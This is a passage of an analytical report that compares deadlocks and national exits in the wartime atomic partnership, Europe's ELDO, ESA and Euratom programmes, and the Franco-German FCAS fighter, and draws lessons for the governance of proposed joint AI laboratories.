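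Chadwick now gave up hope of a British bomb during the war and tried to meet every request Groves made for staff. This left Tube Alloys with a much smaller programme at home, but its scientists learned a great deal in America. However, the Montreal Laboratory, a British and Canadian centre for reactor research, received data from American research reactors but not from the production reactors at Hanford. Groves also withheld information on the chemistry of plutonium and how to separate it from other elements.

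### How the exchange ended after the war

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, the president's home, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments chose to end it. Bush wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was "much disturbed" that the president appeared to have negotiated post-war relations without advice from the Americans who had studied the subject. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement and had to ask the British for one.

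In November 1945 the new leaders, President Truman and Prime Minister Attlee, signed a short memorandum with the Canadian prime minister in which they called for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later described in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* how the three governments failed to agree on what that phrase meant.

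The Combined Policy Committee tried to write a successor to the Quebec Agreement. The American members pointed out that the UN Charter might require them to register it, and they worried that a public agreement would upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans were reluctant to help build them in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

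In April 1946 the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes rather than in a treaty. The Americans, with the Canadian member's support, replied that they would still have to report the change, and the talks ended. Attlee then argued to Truman that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was entitled to information in return. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman answered that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build a plutonium plant.

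In August 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, ended most of the remaining cooperation with Britain by placing strict legal controls on atomic information. The members of Congress who passed it did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. Their Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard a summary of the agreement in May 1947.

### The decision of January 1947

By then Britain had begun a programme. Soon after the war, Lord Halifax told his American colleagues that Britain would set up a research establishment for all aspects of atomic energy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. In October 1945 the British chiefs of staff urged the government to develop a nuclear deterrent without waiting for the international talks, and the government approved a reactor to make plutonium.

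On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The government announced this to Parliament sixteen months later. Ministers resented the American withdrawal from the wartime agreement. They also feared that the United States would return to isolation and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, and that other countries might well develop the weapon too.

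Only the first of these reasons came from the deadlock. A government that feared American isolation or the loss of great-power status would have had reason to build its own bomb even if the exchange had gone well.

Many of the people the British programme needed had learned their work in the joint project. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico. John Cockcroft, who led the new research establishment, had run the Montreal Laboratory. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974), part of the official history of the British programme, covers the recruitment of scientists in Montreal and the work on plutonium separation in Canada, where a pilot plant succeeded. Britain thus acquired some of the knowledge that Groves had withheld. In her earlier volume on the war years, Gowing observed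 that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well entrenched by the time of the Quebec Agreement.

### From the first test to the 1958 agreement

Britain and the United States continued some dealings while Britain built its own bomb, mainly because of uranium. They had split newly available ore equally since July 1946. Britain was accumulating far more than it could use, while the American programme was short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, partly to get at the British stockpile. The resulting arrangement of 7 January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb. The two sides chose nine areas in which they would exchange information as far as their laws allowed. In practice, as Arneson acknowledged, the United States got most of the ore but, because of the 1946 Act, shared less information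 than Britain wanted.

Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Montebello Islands off Western Australia, nearly six years after the ministers' decision and more than seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949. The British hoped that their success would persuade the Americans to cooperate again, but in November the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, and Britain was once more several years behind.

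Britain was also slow to build up a stock of atomic bombs. It had ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and the United States later agreed to provide the Royal Air Force with American bombs until there were enough British ones. In July 1954 the cabinet decided to develop a hydrogen bomb as well, and Britain tested one successfully in November 1957.

On 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to share weapon designs again. Congress had just changed the law to permit such sharing with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons of their own. Britain qualified because it had developed its weapons without American help. The British test was probably not the only reason Congress changed the law. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which gave the Americans a new reason to pool scientific work with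 their allies.

The separation did not lead to a race between Britain and the United States. The Americans were far ahead of Britain and were competing with the Soviet Union, so British work gave them little reason to hurry. The main effect of the separation on the former partners was that the British spent years working out things the Americans already knew.

### Why Britain waited in 1943 and went alone in 1947

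| | 1942–43 | After the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Eight months from Bush's report to the Quebec Agreement, and four more until the rules took effect | Nine months from the failed talks to the decision to build a bomb, and twelve years to the 1958 agreement |
| Hedge | Tube Alloys, with research under way but no production plant | A research establishment, an approved plutonium reactor and staff trained in the joint project |
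| Outside competitor | Germany, which Bush's committee thought might be up to a year ahead | The Soviet Union |
| Britain's exit cost | The chance of a bomb during the war | Very little, since the 1946 Act had already cut off most of the information |

Britain waited about as long in both deadlocks before settling the first and going its own way in the second, so the length of the wait does not explain the different outcomes. In terms of the stopping rule, the chance of a settlement had fallen. In 1943 Roosevelt could end the dispute with a letter, and Churchill could appeal to him directly. From August 1946 even a willing president would have needed Congress to change the law.

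Britain's outside option had improved as well. In 1943 a British bomb would have come too late for the war. In 1947 there was no such deadline, and Britain could carry on with its own programme even if it took six years. It could do so without giving up its seat on the Combined Policy Committee or its share of the ore.

In the worked example, a strong outside competitor made the member leave sooner. Surprisingly, fear of the German programme had the opposite effect on Britain, because working alone would have been even slower. A competitor makes a member leave sooner only if the member can hope to keep up with it alone.

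The British hedge may also have prolonged the second deadlock. By announcing its reactors, Britain gave the American negotiators another reason to withhold plant designs, and their refusal gave Britain another reason to rely on its own programme.

The deadlock's effect on Britain's decision to build its own bomb is hard to judge. The British told Stimson in 1943 that they wanted nuclear weapons after the war, and they approved a reactor before the talks broke down. On that evidence, they would probably have built a bomb anyway. But they also proposed a compromise in April 1946 and kept asking for information afterwards, which they had no need to do if they only wanted an excuse to work alone. With American help, they might have built the same bomb sooner and more cheaply.

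### Exclusion by the stronger partner

One could object that neither episode was a deadlock, since the United States simply shut out a junior partner. This is largely true of 1942–43, when the exchange of information stalled but the American project never stopped. Bush's committee could choose among its three options without British consent.

The talks of 1945–46 were closer to a deadlock. The members of the Combined Policy Committee needed new terms for peacetime, could not agree on any, and had no rule for settling the disagreement. Even so, only Britain lost much by the failure, because the Americans already had the bomb and could wait as long as they liked.

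The British case is weak evidence about a laboratory whose members are roughly equal, where a disagreement could stop everyone's work. It is more useful for judging a laboratory that one member dominates, as in the AI proposals that would give a single state a majority of the votes. Such a laboratory can always make a decision, but a junior member that loses access to the results may start its own programme for the same reasons as a member of a deadlocked one. A majority vote would not have helped Britain in 1946, because the Canadian member sided with the Americans. Together they would have outvoted Britain, which would still have had no plant designs.

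A junior member has some protection if it contributes something the others cannot replace. Bush's committee reviewed each British and Canadian contribution and found that the project could do without nearly all of them. Uranium was harder to replace, and a shortage of it led the Americans to resume negotiations in 1947. In a joint AI laboratory, a member that supplied chips or electricity the others could not get elsewhere would be in a stronger position than one that sent money and engineers.

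A government joining a laboratory dominated by another state would also be safer if that state's legislature had approved the government's right to the models. Churchill relied on an unwritten understanding in 1942, and in 1944 on a paper that American officials later had no authenticated copy of. The Quebec Agreement was in writing, but Congress had never seen it when passing a law that made the agreement largely useless to Britain.

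The Quebec Agreement had another gap. It provided for sharing plant designs only as far as this helped to finish the bomb quickly, so the two governments had to negotiate again once the bomb existed. A laboratory founded to build one AI model would have the same problem as soon as the model was ready, when the dominant member would need its partners least.

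## Europe's joint rocket and joint nuclear laboratories, 1958 to 1979

Britain was the largest contributor to the European rocket project of the 1960s and wanted to leave, whereas in the atomic project it had been the junior partner and had wanted more cooperation than it got. Its partners in the rocket project could not easily continue without it, because Britain built the rocket's first stage.

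The joint rocket began as Blue Streak, a British nuclear missile that the Soviet Union could have destroyed in its silos. The British government cancelled the missile in April 1960, after spending about £60 million on it, and then looked for European partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. Keeping the teams together during the search cost £350,000 a month. *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987* (Krige and Russo, 2000) describes a project that politicians wanted and many experts opposed. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, hoped a joint rocket would help Britain's planned application to join the Common Market. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, agreed to take part against the advice of his experts.

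Seven countries signed the convention of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) in 1962, and it took effect in February 1964. They divided the work on its rocket, Europa, as follows.

| Member | Task | Share of the cost at first | Share from 1967 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | First stage, Blue Streak | 38.79% | 27% |
| France | Second stage, Coralie | 23.93% | 25% |
| West Germany | Third stage, Astris | 22.01% | 27% |
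| Italy | Test satellite | 9.78% | 12% |
| Belgium | Ground guidance station | 2.85% | 9% together with the Netherlands |
| Netherlands | Radio links for flight data | 2.64% | See Belgium |
| Australia | Launch site at Woomera | In kind | In kind |

Each government managed its own part and placed the contracts with its own firms, while ELDO's secretariat could do little more than coordinate. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, a founder of CERN, had warned in 1961 that stages built in different countries would be hard to fit together, and that the countries would quarrel if the stages did not fit.

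The members had planned to spend $196 million over five years. By the end of 1965 the estimate had risen to $335 million. In July 1966 they set a ceiling of $626 million, although part of this increase paid for a better rocket. The new version, Europa II, was to take off from a new base in French Guiana and carry a communications satellite towards geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

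Blue Streak flew well from 1964 onwards, but the other stages did not. Coralie failed in both 1967 flights. Astris stopped five seconds after ignition in November 1968 and failed again in July 1969. In June 1970 a faulty valve in Astris and a nose cone that failed to separate kept the rocket from reaching orbit.

### Britain's retreat, 1966 to 1969

By 1966 Britain had lost most of its reasons for belonging to ELDO. De Gaulle had vetoed its entry to the Common Market in January 1963. Britain's stage of the Europa rocket worked, so most of its future payments would go towards the French and German stages. In April the British minister, Fred Mulley, told his colleagues that Europa would be out of date by the time it was ready and would cost more than American launchers. In June Britain wrote that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments.

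The other members replied that the convention obliged Britain to finish a programme it had started. The Dutch minister complained that Britain was leaving after the project had paid for the development of the British stage, while the Netherlands had gained very little so far. But the other members needed Blue Streak, and in July they cut Britain's share to 27% to keep it in the project.

This compromise lasted less than two years. In April 1968 Britain announced that it would pay nothing above the $626 million ceiling. A month later an ELDO working group estimated that the programme would cost between $710 million and $770 million. The British government said it would support space projects that were likely to pay for themselves, and it did not think a European launcher would. France replied that it would continue only if all the members paid for the current plan and Britain also helped develop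 later rockets. Théo Lefèvre, the Belgian minister who tried to mediate, concluded in October that the members could not break the deadlock within the existing programme.

To stay close to the ceiling, ELDO proposed plans that cut back or cancelled the advanced test satellite it had promised Italy in 1966. Italy demanded similar work in return. In December 1968 Britain and Italy both refused to vote for the 1969 budget. The convention allowed a member to declare itself "not interested" in a further programme, and both argued that the latest cut-down plan was a further programme. ELDO kept going under a rule called provisional twelfths, which released one month's money at a time until the members agreed on a budget.

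They agreed in April 1969 that Britain would pay £11 million for 1969 to 1971. It would otherwise have owed £16.9 million, according to the forecast that the technology minister, Tony Benn, had given Parliament (Hansard, 1968). Italy's contribution fell by about $10 million, and the four other paying members made up the difference.

Britain's refusal to pay more had led to the cuts, which took away much of what Italy had joined for. This could have led members to leave one after another, but Italy stayed and supported studies of a successor, Europa III.

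Britain left on considerate terms, promising to supply Blue Streak until at least 1976 if the buyers paid for it and ordered in time. The others could therefore continue with Europa II, but they designed Europa III without a British stage because the supply was guaranteed only until 1976.

Britain planned to buy American launches instead of replacing the joint rocket with a large national one. It could have built one by putting its smaller Black Knight rocket on top of Blue Streak, as a former minister had pointed out. In 1971 it also cancelled Black Arrow, a small national launcher. The deadlock argument therefore fits Britain's departure from the joint programme but not what it did afterwards, because the British government did not want a rocket of any kind enough to race for one.

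### American launches and the Symphonie satellite

Buying American launches suited only countries that could accept the conditions. The United States was willing to launch scientific satellites, but was less willing to launch communications satellites because they could compete with Intelsat, the international organisation that ran commercial satellite links and in which the Americans had the most influence. France and Germany were building one such satellite, Symphonie, and intended to launch it on Europa II.

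In September 1970 Lefèvre led a European delegation to Washington to find out what the Americans would offer. The Nixon administration was planning the space shuttle and wanted European help. If Europe contributed about $1 billion, a tenth of the estimated development cost, the United States would launch European satellites for any peaceful purpose without deciding each case separately. But the promise would no longer bind the Americans if two thirds of Intelsat's members found that a European communications system would harm Intelsat economically.

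Britain and France drew opposite conclusions from this offer. The British minister said his country had no plans for a satellite that would conflict with Intelsat, so he saw no need for a European rocket. The French minister thought the guarantee inadequate, because it was weakest for the satellites most likely to make money. France also had a political interest in satellite links with North Africa, and the Americans were even less likely to guarantee a launch for a system that reached beyond Europe.

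In the stopping rule, N is the value of doing without the joint project. The American conditions lowered N for France but hardly changed it for Britain. France therefore had more to lose if the members failed to agree on a rocket. It was also less willing to accept a compromise that left out the rocket.

On 4 November 1970 Belgium, France and Germany lost patience and announced that they would go ahead with a full programme of satellites and launchers. Others could apply for associate membership if they wanted only part of it. Later that month the three countries refused to approve some future spending by the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), a separate body that built scientific satellites. France also threatened to veto ESRO's spending limit for the next three years. ESRO had launched three satellites in 1968 and was working well, but its main members were the same governments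 that could not agree on a rocket.

Europa II flew only once, on 5 November 1971, and failed. By then France and Germany were paying 90% of its cost, according to daviddarling.info. The governments cancelled it in 1973, which left Symphonie without a European launcher.

American rockets put two Symphonie satellites into orbit, in December 1974 and August 1975. The United States agreed to launch them on condition that France and Germany used them for experiments and did not sell services commercially. European governments had already decided to build their own rocket in July 1973, before either launch, although people often cite these conditions as the reason. The terms offered in 1970 are better evidence of what influenced the governments. The Symphonie launches mainly strengthened support for the decision afterwards, by showing that the French had been right to worry.

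### The packages of 1971 and 1973

The members ended the deadlock by creating optional programmes, which are projects inside a joint organisation that only the interested members join and pay for.

The idea of letting members choose which programmes to join had several beginnings. At the ELDO talks in 1966 the Italian minister said that a future space organisation would have to be flexible, because not every member would want to take part in every programme. ESRO tried this in 1968. Italy had blocked ESRO's budget because Italian firms were getting too little work on two satellites, and the director general, Hermann Bondi, suggested making one of the satellites a special project for the states that wanted it. In November of that year a committee of senior officials under J. Spaey proposed a similar arrangement for all European space work. Every member would have to support research and satellites,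 but could choose whether to support the rocket. Krige and Russo explain that the committee designed this arrangement to keep Britain in.

The members still disagreed about how a programme should move from one stage to the next. Britain wanted a unanimous vote each time, so that it could stop paying if the economics looked bad. Its partners wanted majority votes, because otherwise one state could block a half-built project. Under ESRO's 1973 agreement on communications satellites, two thirds of the participants could approve the yearly budget or change the overall cost limit. Participants could withdraw only if the estimated cost rose more than 20% above that limit for reasons other than inflation.

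Two bargains, in 1971 and 1973, put these ideas into practice. Under the first, ESRO kept a science programme that all members paid for and added optional programmes, such as communications satellites. New Space Economy's *A History of the European Space Agency 1958 to 1987* describes the two bargains as the basis of the new agency's programme.

On 31 July 1973 ministers agreed on the second package, which included a rocket later named Ariane. France had proposed the rocket in December 1972 as a simpler and cheaper replacement for Europa III, with a first stage that would build on the Europa III design. France offered to pay for most of it and to cover cost overruns beyond an agreed margin. The French space agency, CNES, would manage the whole project, which would avoid repeating ELDO's division into national stages under a weak secretariat.

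Germany was more interested in working with the Americans and wanted to build Spacelab, a laboratory for the shuttle's cargo bay. Britain wanted Marots, a communications satellite for ships. Each of the three countries would lead its own project and contribute to the others.

| Project | Leader and approximate share | Other large members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane | France, a little over 60% | Germany about 20%, Britain 2–3% |
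| Spacelab | Germany, just over half | France about 10%, Britain about 6% |
| Marots | Britain, just over half | Several members shared the rest |

Britain only had to decide that help with Marots was worth a small payment towards Ariane, not that a European rocket made economic sense. Adding more projects also gave the governments more ways to divide the benefits, which in bargaining theory makes agreement easier. The deal was possible because the three countries had different priorities. If all three had insisted on leading the rocket project, Spacelab and Marots would have been little compensation for the two that did not get it.

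The governments signed the European Space Agency (ESA) convention on 30 May 1975, merging ELDO and ESRO. In *Fifty years of European cooperation in space* (Space Daily, 2014), ESA attributes the merger to ELDO's troubles, ESRO's tight budget and the turn towards cooperation with NASA.

Under the convention, all members pay for the science programme and the agency's general costs in proportion to their national incomes. Other programmes are optional, and a member takes part unless it formally declares that it is not interested. A member that opts out of a programme has no vote on it. According to ESA, the weather satellite Meteosat was one of the early optional programmes.

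National quarrels continued under optional programmes. In November 1973 ESRO's staff recommended one group of companies to build a test communications satellite. The member states rejected the recommendation by six votes to three and gave the contract to a rival group whose bid the staff had judged weaker. The majority wanted to keep that group in business and save jobs in their own countries.

In October 1974 Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain each wanted to host the satellite's control station. Belgium was so angry that it threatened to raise the state of the organisation with ministers. The council postponed the decision for three weeks, then rejected the Belgian site by five votes to four and chose the Italian one by seven to one. Belgium stayed in the organisation despite losing. The governments still put their own industries first, but a dispute of this kind no longer had to stop the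 project.

Ariane flew successfully for the first time on 24 December 1979. In 1962 ELDO had expected to finish Europa by December 1966, so European countries got a working joint satellite launcher thirteen years later than planned.

### Euratom's Joint Research Centre

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began work in 1958 with six members: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. One of its tasks was to run a Joint Research Centre. According to *International Organization*'s summary of activities, *European Communities* (2009), Italy handed over its national laboratory at Ispra in March 1961, and Euratom expected to have 1,500 staff there by the end of 1962. It was also setting up smaller centres in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands.

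The centre worked under five-year programmes, which the Council of Ministers had to approve unanimously. Ispra's most ambitious project was Orgel, a design for a power reactor that would use heavy water to sustain the nuclear reaction and an organic liquid to remove heat. Ispra built a large test reactor, Essor, to develop it.

Euratom's members disagreed about what kind of reactor Europe should build. France used natural uranium, so it did not have to buy enriched uranium from the United States, and it wanted Euratom to do the same. It saw this as a way to protect its military and energy independence, according to Science Business' *40 years of Framework Programmes*. The other members preferred enriched-uranium reactors, for which American companies could supply the technology and the fuel.

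The second five-year programme ended in 1967, and the Council could not agree on a third, so it adopted a research budget for only one year. The members had been arguing about the next budget since 1965, according to CVCE, a digital archive on European integration. In 1968 the European Commission suggested ways to improve the research in a White Paper, which Communauté européenne discussed in *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968). The ministers met on 28 November and again failed to decide. On 20 December they reached a compromise that kept Euratom in existence but did not settle what the centre was for.

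This left the staff working on monthly provisional budgets, under constant threat of redundancy or closure, and they went on strike. Old programmes continued from year to year, but the members started few new ones together. Governments instead put more of their effort into supplementary programmes, which each state could join or ignore, and the joint programme shrank. Nobody built an Orgel power station, and the Community gave up the project.

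In November 1969 France decided to stop using natural uranium in its new power stations, which removed the main technical disagreement. According to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, Emanuele Gazzo, the editor of a news agency that covered the Community, hoped the decision would revive Euratom. But by then the members had put their money and industrial plans into national programmes, and Euratom did not revive. France went on to build American-style reactors under licence, and German industry developed its own version of the technology.

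The same thing happened with fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use and were then seen by many engineers as the future of nuclear power. France completed its own prototype, Phénix, in 1973, the same year that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands began building another at Kalkar. This looks more like competition between separate programmes than anything that came out of ELDO does, although the governments seem to have been thinking more about energy supplies and exports than about beating each other.

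The Council finally agreed on a new four-year programme on 5 February 1973. The centre had about 1,950 staff that May, and the government expected the number to fall to at most 1,435 over the programme (Hansard, 1973). Ispra worked on reactor safety, with advice from manufacturers, licensing authorities and national laboratories, according to CORDIS's *Research and training programme (Euratom)*. This work was useful, but individual countries now made the main decisions about which reactors to develop and build.

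The centre itself survived. In the late 1980s it had about 2,260 staff and still got nearly all its money from the Community, according to The Scientist's *Joint Centers to Seek Outside Funds*.

### A joint rocket but national reactors

Euratom is weaker evidence that deadlock causes national programmes than it first appears. France had chosen natural uranium before Euratom existed, and Ispra had begun as an Italian laboratory. National programmes therefore helped cause the deadlock, and only later resulted from it. The deadlock probably removed the chance of a joint programme for the next generation of reactors. By the time the members stopped arguing about uranium, there was much less for a joint programme to do.

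The joint rocket and the joint reactor fared differently partly because of what the Americans were willing to sell. They sold reactor designs and fuel, so the members of Euratom, apart from France at first, could give up on a joint reactor without losing much. However, a country that wanted to run a commercial communications satellite could not be sure the Americans would launch it. Dependence on the United States helped hold the rocket partnership together, but only among the governments that distrusted the Americans as a supplier.

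The rocket also had a sponsor, France, which wanted it enough to pay for most of it and take on the risk of large overruns. No member of Euratom made a similar offer for Orgel. Optional programmes cannot make up for the lack of a sponsor, since both organisations had them. Euratom's members used them to spend their money elsewhere. In the 1973 space package, governments negotiated the optional projects together, so that each had to contribute to something its partners wanted, and they kept a science programme that nobody could leave.

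Provisional budgets kept both organisations open but did not force their members to make decisions. At ELDO, a fixed spending limit and repeated launch failures made it hard to continue as before. But at Ispra, staff could carry on with their old work, and governments put off a decision for more than five years. In a long dispute, a rule that carries the budget over may give members time to build up their own programmes without openly abandoning the joint one.

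France chose Ariane's design, managed the work and paid most of the bill, so one could argue that Ariane was a French national programme that other countries helped fund. France might eventually have built a similar rocket alone. But its partners contributed more than a third of the money and got work for their industries and a launcher they could use, while France got other governments with a stake in Ariane's success. Although the deadlock moved control of the rocket to one country, France stayed in the joint organisation and the others had no need to build rivals.

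## The Franco-German fighter aircraft, 2017 to 2026

France stayed in the joint space organisation because it was allowed to run the rocket programme. But it has twice joined a partnership to build a fighter aircraft, failed to get the control it wanted and decided to build its own. When this happened in 1985, the other partners continued with a joint aircraft, but in 2026 the remaining partners had no aircraft to continue with.

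### The split of 1985

In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain discussed building a common fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft than its partners did, partly so that it could fly from carriers. France also wanted the French manufacturer Dassault to lead the design and get a large share of the work. In 1985 France left and Dassault built the Rafale, while the other four countries built the Eurofighter.

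France's departure did not lead the other four countries to leave, but their progress was slow. According to Panorama's *Nuovi caccia francesi, Germania fuori dai giochi*, the Eurofighter prototype first flew in March 1994 and the aircraft entered service in 2003, eighteen years after the split. French demands therefore cannot have been the only cause of delay.

The cost of the split is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the common aircraft would have cost, but the five countries certainly paid to develop two fighters instead of one. The split also left Dassault, which makes the Rafale, competing with Airbus, which makes the Eurofighter for Germany and Spain. When France and Germany tried again, they needed these two rivals to design an aircraft together.

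### The plan of 2017

President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017. It was to consist of a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them all. Spain joined in 2019 and officially became the third member the following year. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost of the whole project at €100 billion. The partners hoped to fly a demonstrator, a test version of the fighter, in 2026 and have the final aircraft in service in 2040.

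In 2019 the companies agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus would lead work on the drones and the combat cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*. The split was less balanced than it looked, because the fighter was by far the largest item in the budget and Airbus was only Dassault's associate on it.

### Leadership and know-how

Dassault wanted the final say on the fighter's specifications and suppliers. Its chief executive, Éric Trappier, argued that such a project needs one real leader. In 2021 and 2022 the German side asked for the final say on the flight controls, the cockpit and stealth, all of which were Dassault's job as lead company. These details come from *The Death of FCAS*, an article in the newsletter The French Dispatch that strongly favours the French side but draws on trade reporting from the time.

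The companies also quarrelled over who could use the technology afterwards. Ingo Gerhartz, then head of the German air force, wanted the companies to share their rights so that every partner could develop its own aircraft later. Trappier asked how he would be protected from competition if he shared Dassault's knowledge and the programme ended two years later. Michael Schoellhorn, head of Airbus's defence division, complained that Dassault wanted to supply "black boxes", parts whose workings it would keep secret, and to reduce Airbus to a supplier.

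Both positions make sense if each side thought the partnership might fail. Germany wanted rights that would still be useful after a break-up, and Dassault did not want to train a future competitor. These precautions made a settlement less likely, and so a break-up more likely, years before anyone left.

Spain's entry made matters worse for Dassault. France had led the project when it had two members. Spain took part through Airbus, which then represented two of the three countries, and Dassault's share of the work fell to a third. By 2022 the companies were sending their disagreements to the three governments' procurement agencies, where Airbus in effect had two votes to Dassault's one. Dassault could therefore lose a dispute to Airbus even though Dassault was in charge of the fighter. Trappier complained about this to the French Senate in March 2021 and was still talking about it in March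 2026.

A joint AI laboratory could have the same problem when it admits a new member. The existing members may welcome the newcomer's money, and the trouble may start only later, when one of them finds that it no longer controls the decisions it cares about most.

The quarrel did not stop the project at first. At the end of 2022, after almost two years of argument, the partners signed a €3.2 billion contract for phase 1B, in which they would develop the technology. But they had not settled who would lead, and the same dispute came back when they had to decide on phase 2, which covered the demonstrator.

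### The failure to start phase 2

The partners missed their December 2025 deadline for agreeing on the next step, and the project was deadlocked because they had no rule for resolving the disagreement. D'Urso (2026), in *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program*, writes that the date for entering service had already slipped from 2040 to at least 2045.

Dassault wanted more of the work than Airbus, which insisted on equal shares. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* puts Dassault's demand at 80%.

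France and Germany also disagreed about what kind of aircraft to build, which different shares of the work would not have settled. France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, while Germany needed neither capability. Germany's new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether a manned fighter of this generation still made sense for his air force.

Airbus suggested building two aircraft, which would have given each side its own project, as in the space package of 1973. But here both companies wanted to lead the fighter, and building two would have lost much of the money that sharing one was meant to save.

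Macron and Merz tried for months to bring the companies together, and a mediation in the spring of 2026 also failed. At a summit in Montenegro in early June, Merz proposed to Macron ending the joint fighter project. German officials told Reuters that both men had concluded the deadlock could not be broken. The news came out on 8 June, and Merz confirmed it two days later at the Berlin air show, where Dassault and Airbus had presented their partnership in 2018.

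In July Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had ended but would continue on other parts, including the combat cloud. A European source told Reuters that keeping the name FCAS for these parts would let Macron avoid declaring the whole project dead.

The cloud is probably more than a face-saving device, because European air forces will have to exchange data in a war whichever aircraft they fly. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told parliament in October that France must keep working on the cloud with Germany and others. He and his German counterpart want common requirements.

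### The cost of leaving at each phase

The partners committed their money in steps, which made the programme much cheaper to leave early on.

| Phase | Committed by then | What a member would lose by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1A, from 2020 | About €155 million | Early studies and some goodwill |
| Phase 1B, from the end of 2022 | About €3.4 billion in total | Access to its partners' technology, and several years |
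| Phase 2, which never began | More, for a demonstrator | Probably also its part in a half-built aircraft and its suppliers |

By June 2026 the partners had committed about 3.4% of the estimated total. They could not recover that money by leaving, so what each would lose by leaving depended on how much of the results it could still use. The last row is partly a guess, but building an aircraft together would have tied their suppliers together much more closely than separate studies did. The end of a phase is also a convenient time to leave, because a member can decline to sign the next contract.

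France lost less than Germany. Bellanger said that the years of work on FCAS "haven't been wasted" and that the French teams would continue nationally with what they had learned about the aircraft, stealth and the cloud. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) points out that Germany would need new government structures, industrial partners and development work for a new programme with Sweden. Sweden has not yet done some of the planning that Germany had already done for FCAS.

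The break-up seems to have done little diplomatic harm to either government. Merz said soon afterwards the two countries would agree on new defence cooperation the following month, according to Aviation Week's *German Chancellor Teases Defense Work With France After FCAS Split*.

### France's national fighter

France had the strongest fallback if the joint programme failed. It already had Dassault to design an aircraft, Safran for the engine and Thales for the electronics, and it was planning a new version of the Rafale, the F5, for the 2030s. Trappier said that these companies could develop the next fighter for "well below" €50 billion.

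That is about half the estimate for FCAS, but the FCAS figure was a total for three countries and also included drones and the combat cloud. If France had paid a third of €100 billion, its bill would have been about €33 billion. A €40 billion national fighter would therefore cost France more than its share of the entire joint system. In return, France would choose the design and keep all the work for its own companies.

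In September the government signed the first contracts to prepare for the Rafale F5. In *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*, Boero (2026) expected the F5 to enter full development at the end of the year. In October the armed forces ministry scheduled the new fighter's prototype phase to start in 2027 and the development of the production aircraft to start in 2029 (Lausson, 2026, *Successeur du Rafale*). Bellanger now calls the aircraft a national programme. Other countries may cooperate, but he does not want the project to depend on them.

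Money could still be a problem. France had hoped that the United Arab Emirates would help pay for its plans. Without the Emirates' contribution, the bill has risen to €5 billion, according to *« C'est fini. C'est derrière nous. »* (Leclerc, 2026). Going by Trappier's figure, that can cover only a small part of the work.

France also needed the new fighter sooner than Germany did. The aircraft has to carry a nuclear missile, the ASN4G, in 2050, so Bellanger wants it to be flying conventional missions in 2040. For him, a joint aircraft that arrived in 2045 would have been five years late. Each delay made the joint project less valuable to France, whereas the worked example keeps that value fixed. A member in France's position would therefore leave sooner than in the example.

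### Germany's search for partners

Germany had gained some time by ordering American F-35 fighters in 2022 to replace its old Tornado jets. But the F-35s do not replace the Eurofighter, and they give German companies no new aircraft to design.

Within days of the break-up, Airbus and seven other German companies launched Team Gen 6 with a group of Spanish firms to work on a new European fighter (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). The German partners include the engine maker MTU and the electronics company Hensoldt.

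The other possibility was the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are building a fighter for 2035. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *GCAP* (2026) traces the programme to the merger of a British and a Japanese project in late 2022. Edgewing, a company the three countries' industries own jointly, runs the development. On 8 October 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a part in the programme. Berlin agreed to talks but said it had not made even a preliminary choice.

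Two weeks later Politico reported on an internal German paper in which defence ministry officials recommended Sweden and Spain as better partners than GCAP. The officials also proposed a joint venture between Airbus and the Swedish manufacturer Saab, whose Gripen fighter would fill the gap until the new aircraft was ready. Linnemann notes that someone may have leaked the paper to get Germany better terms from GCAP.

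In November the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in an interview that he would make a basic decision on fighter jet cooperation by the end of March 2027, according to the summary in finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). He named two options and ruled out a purely German aircraft.

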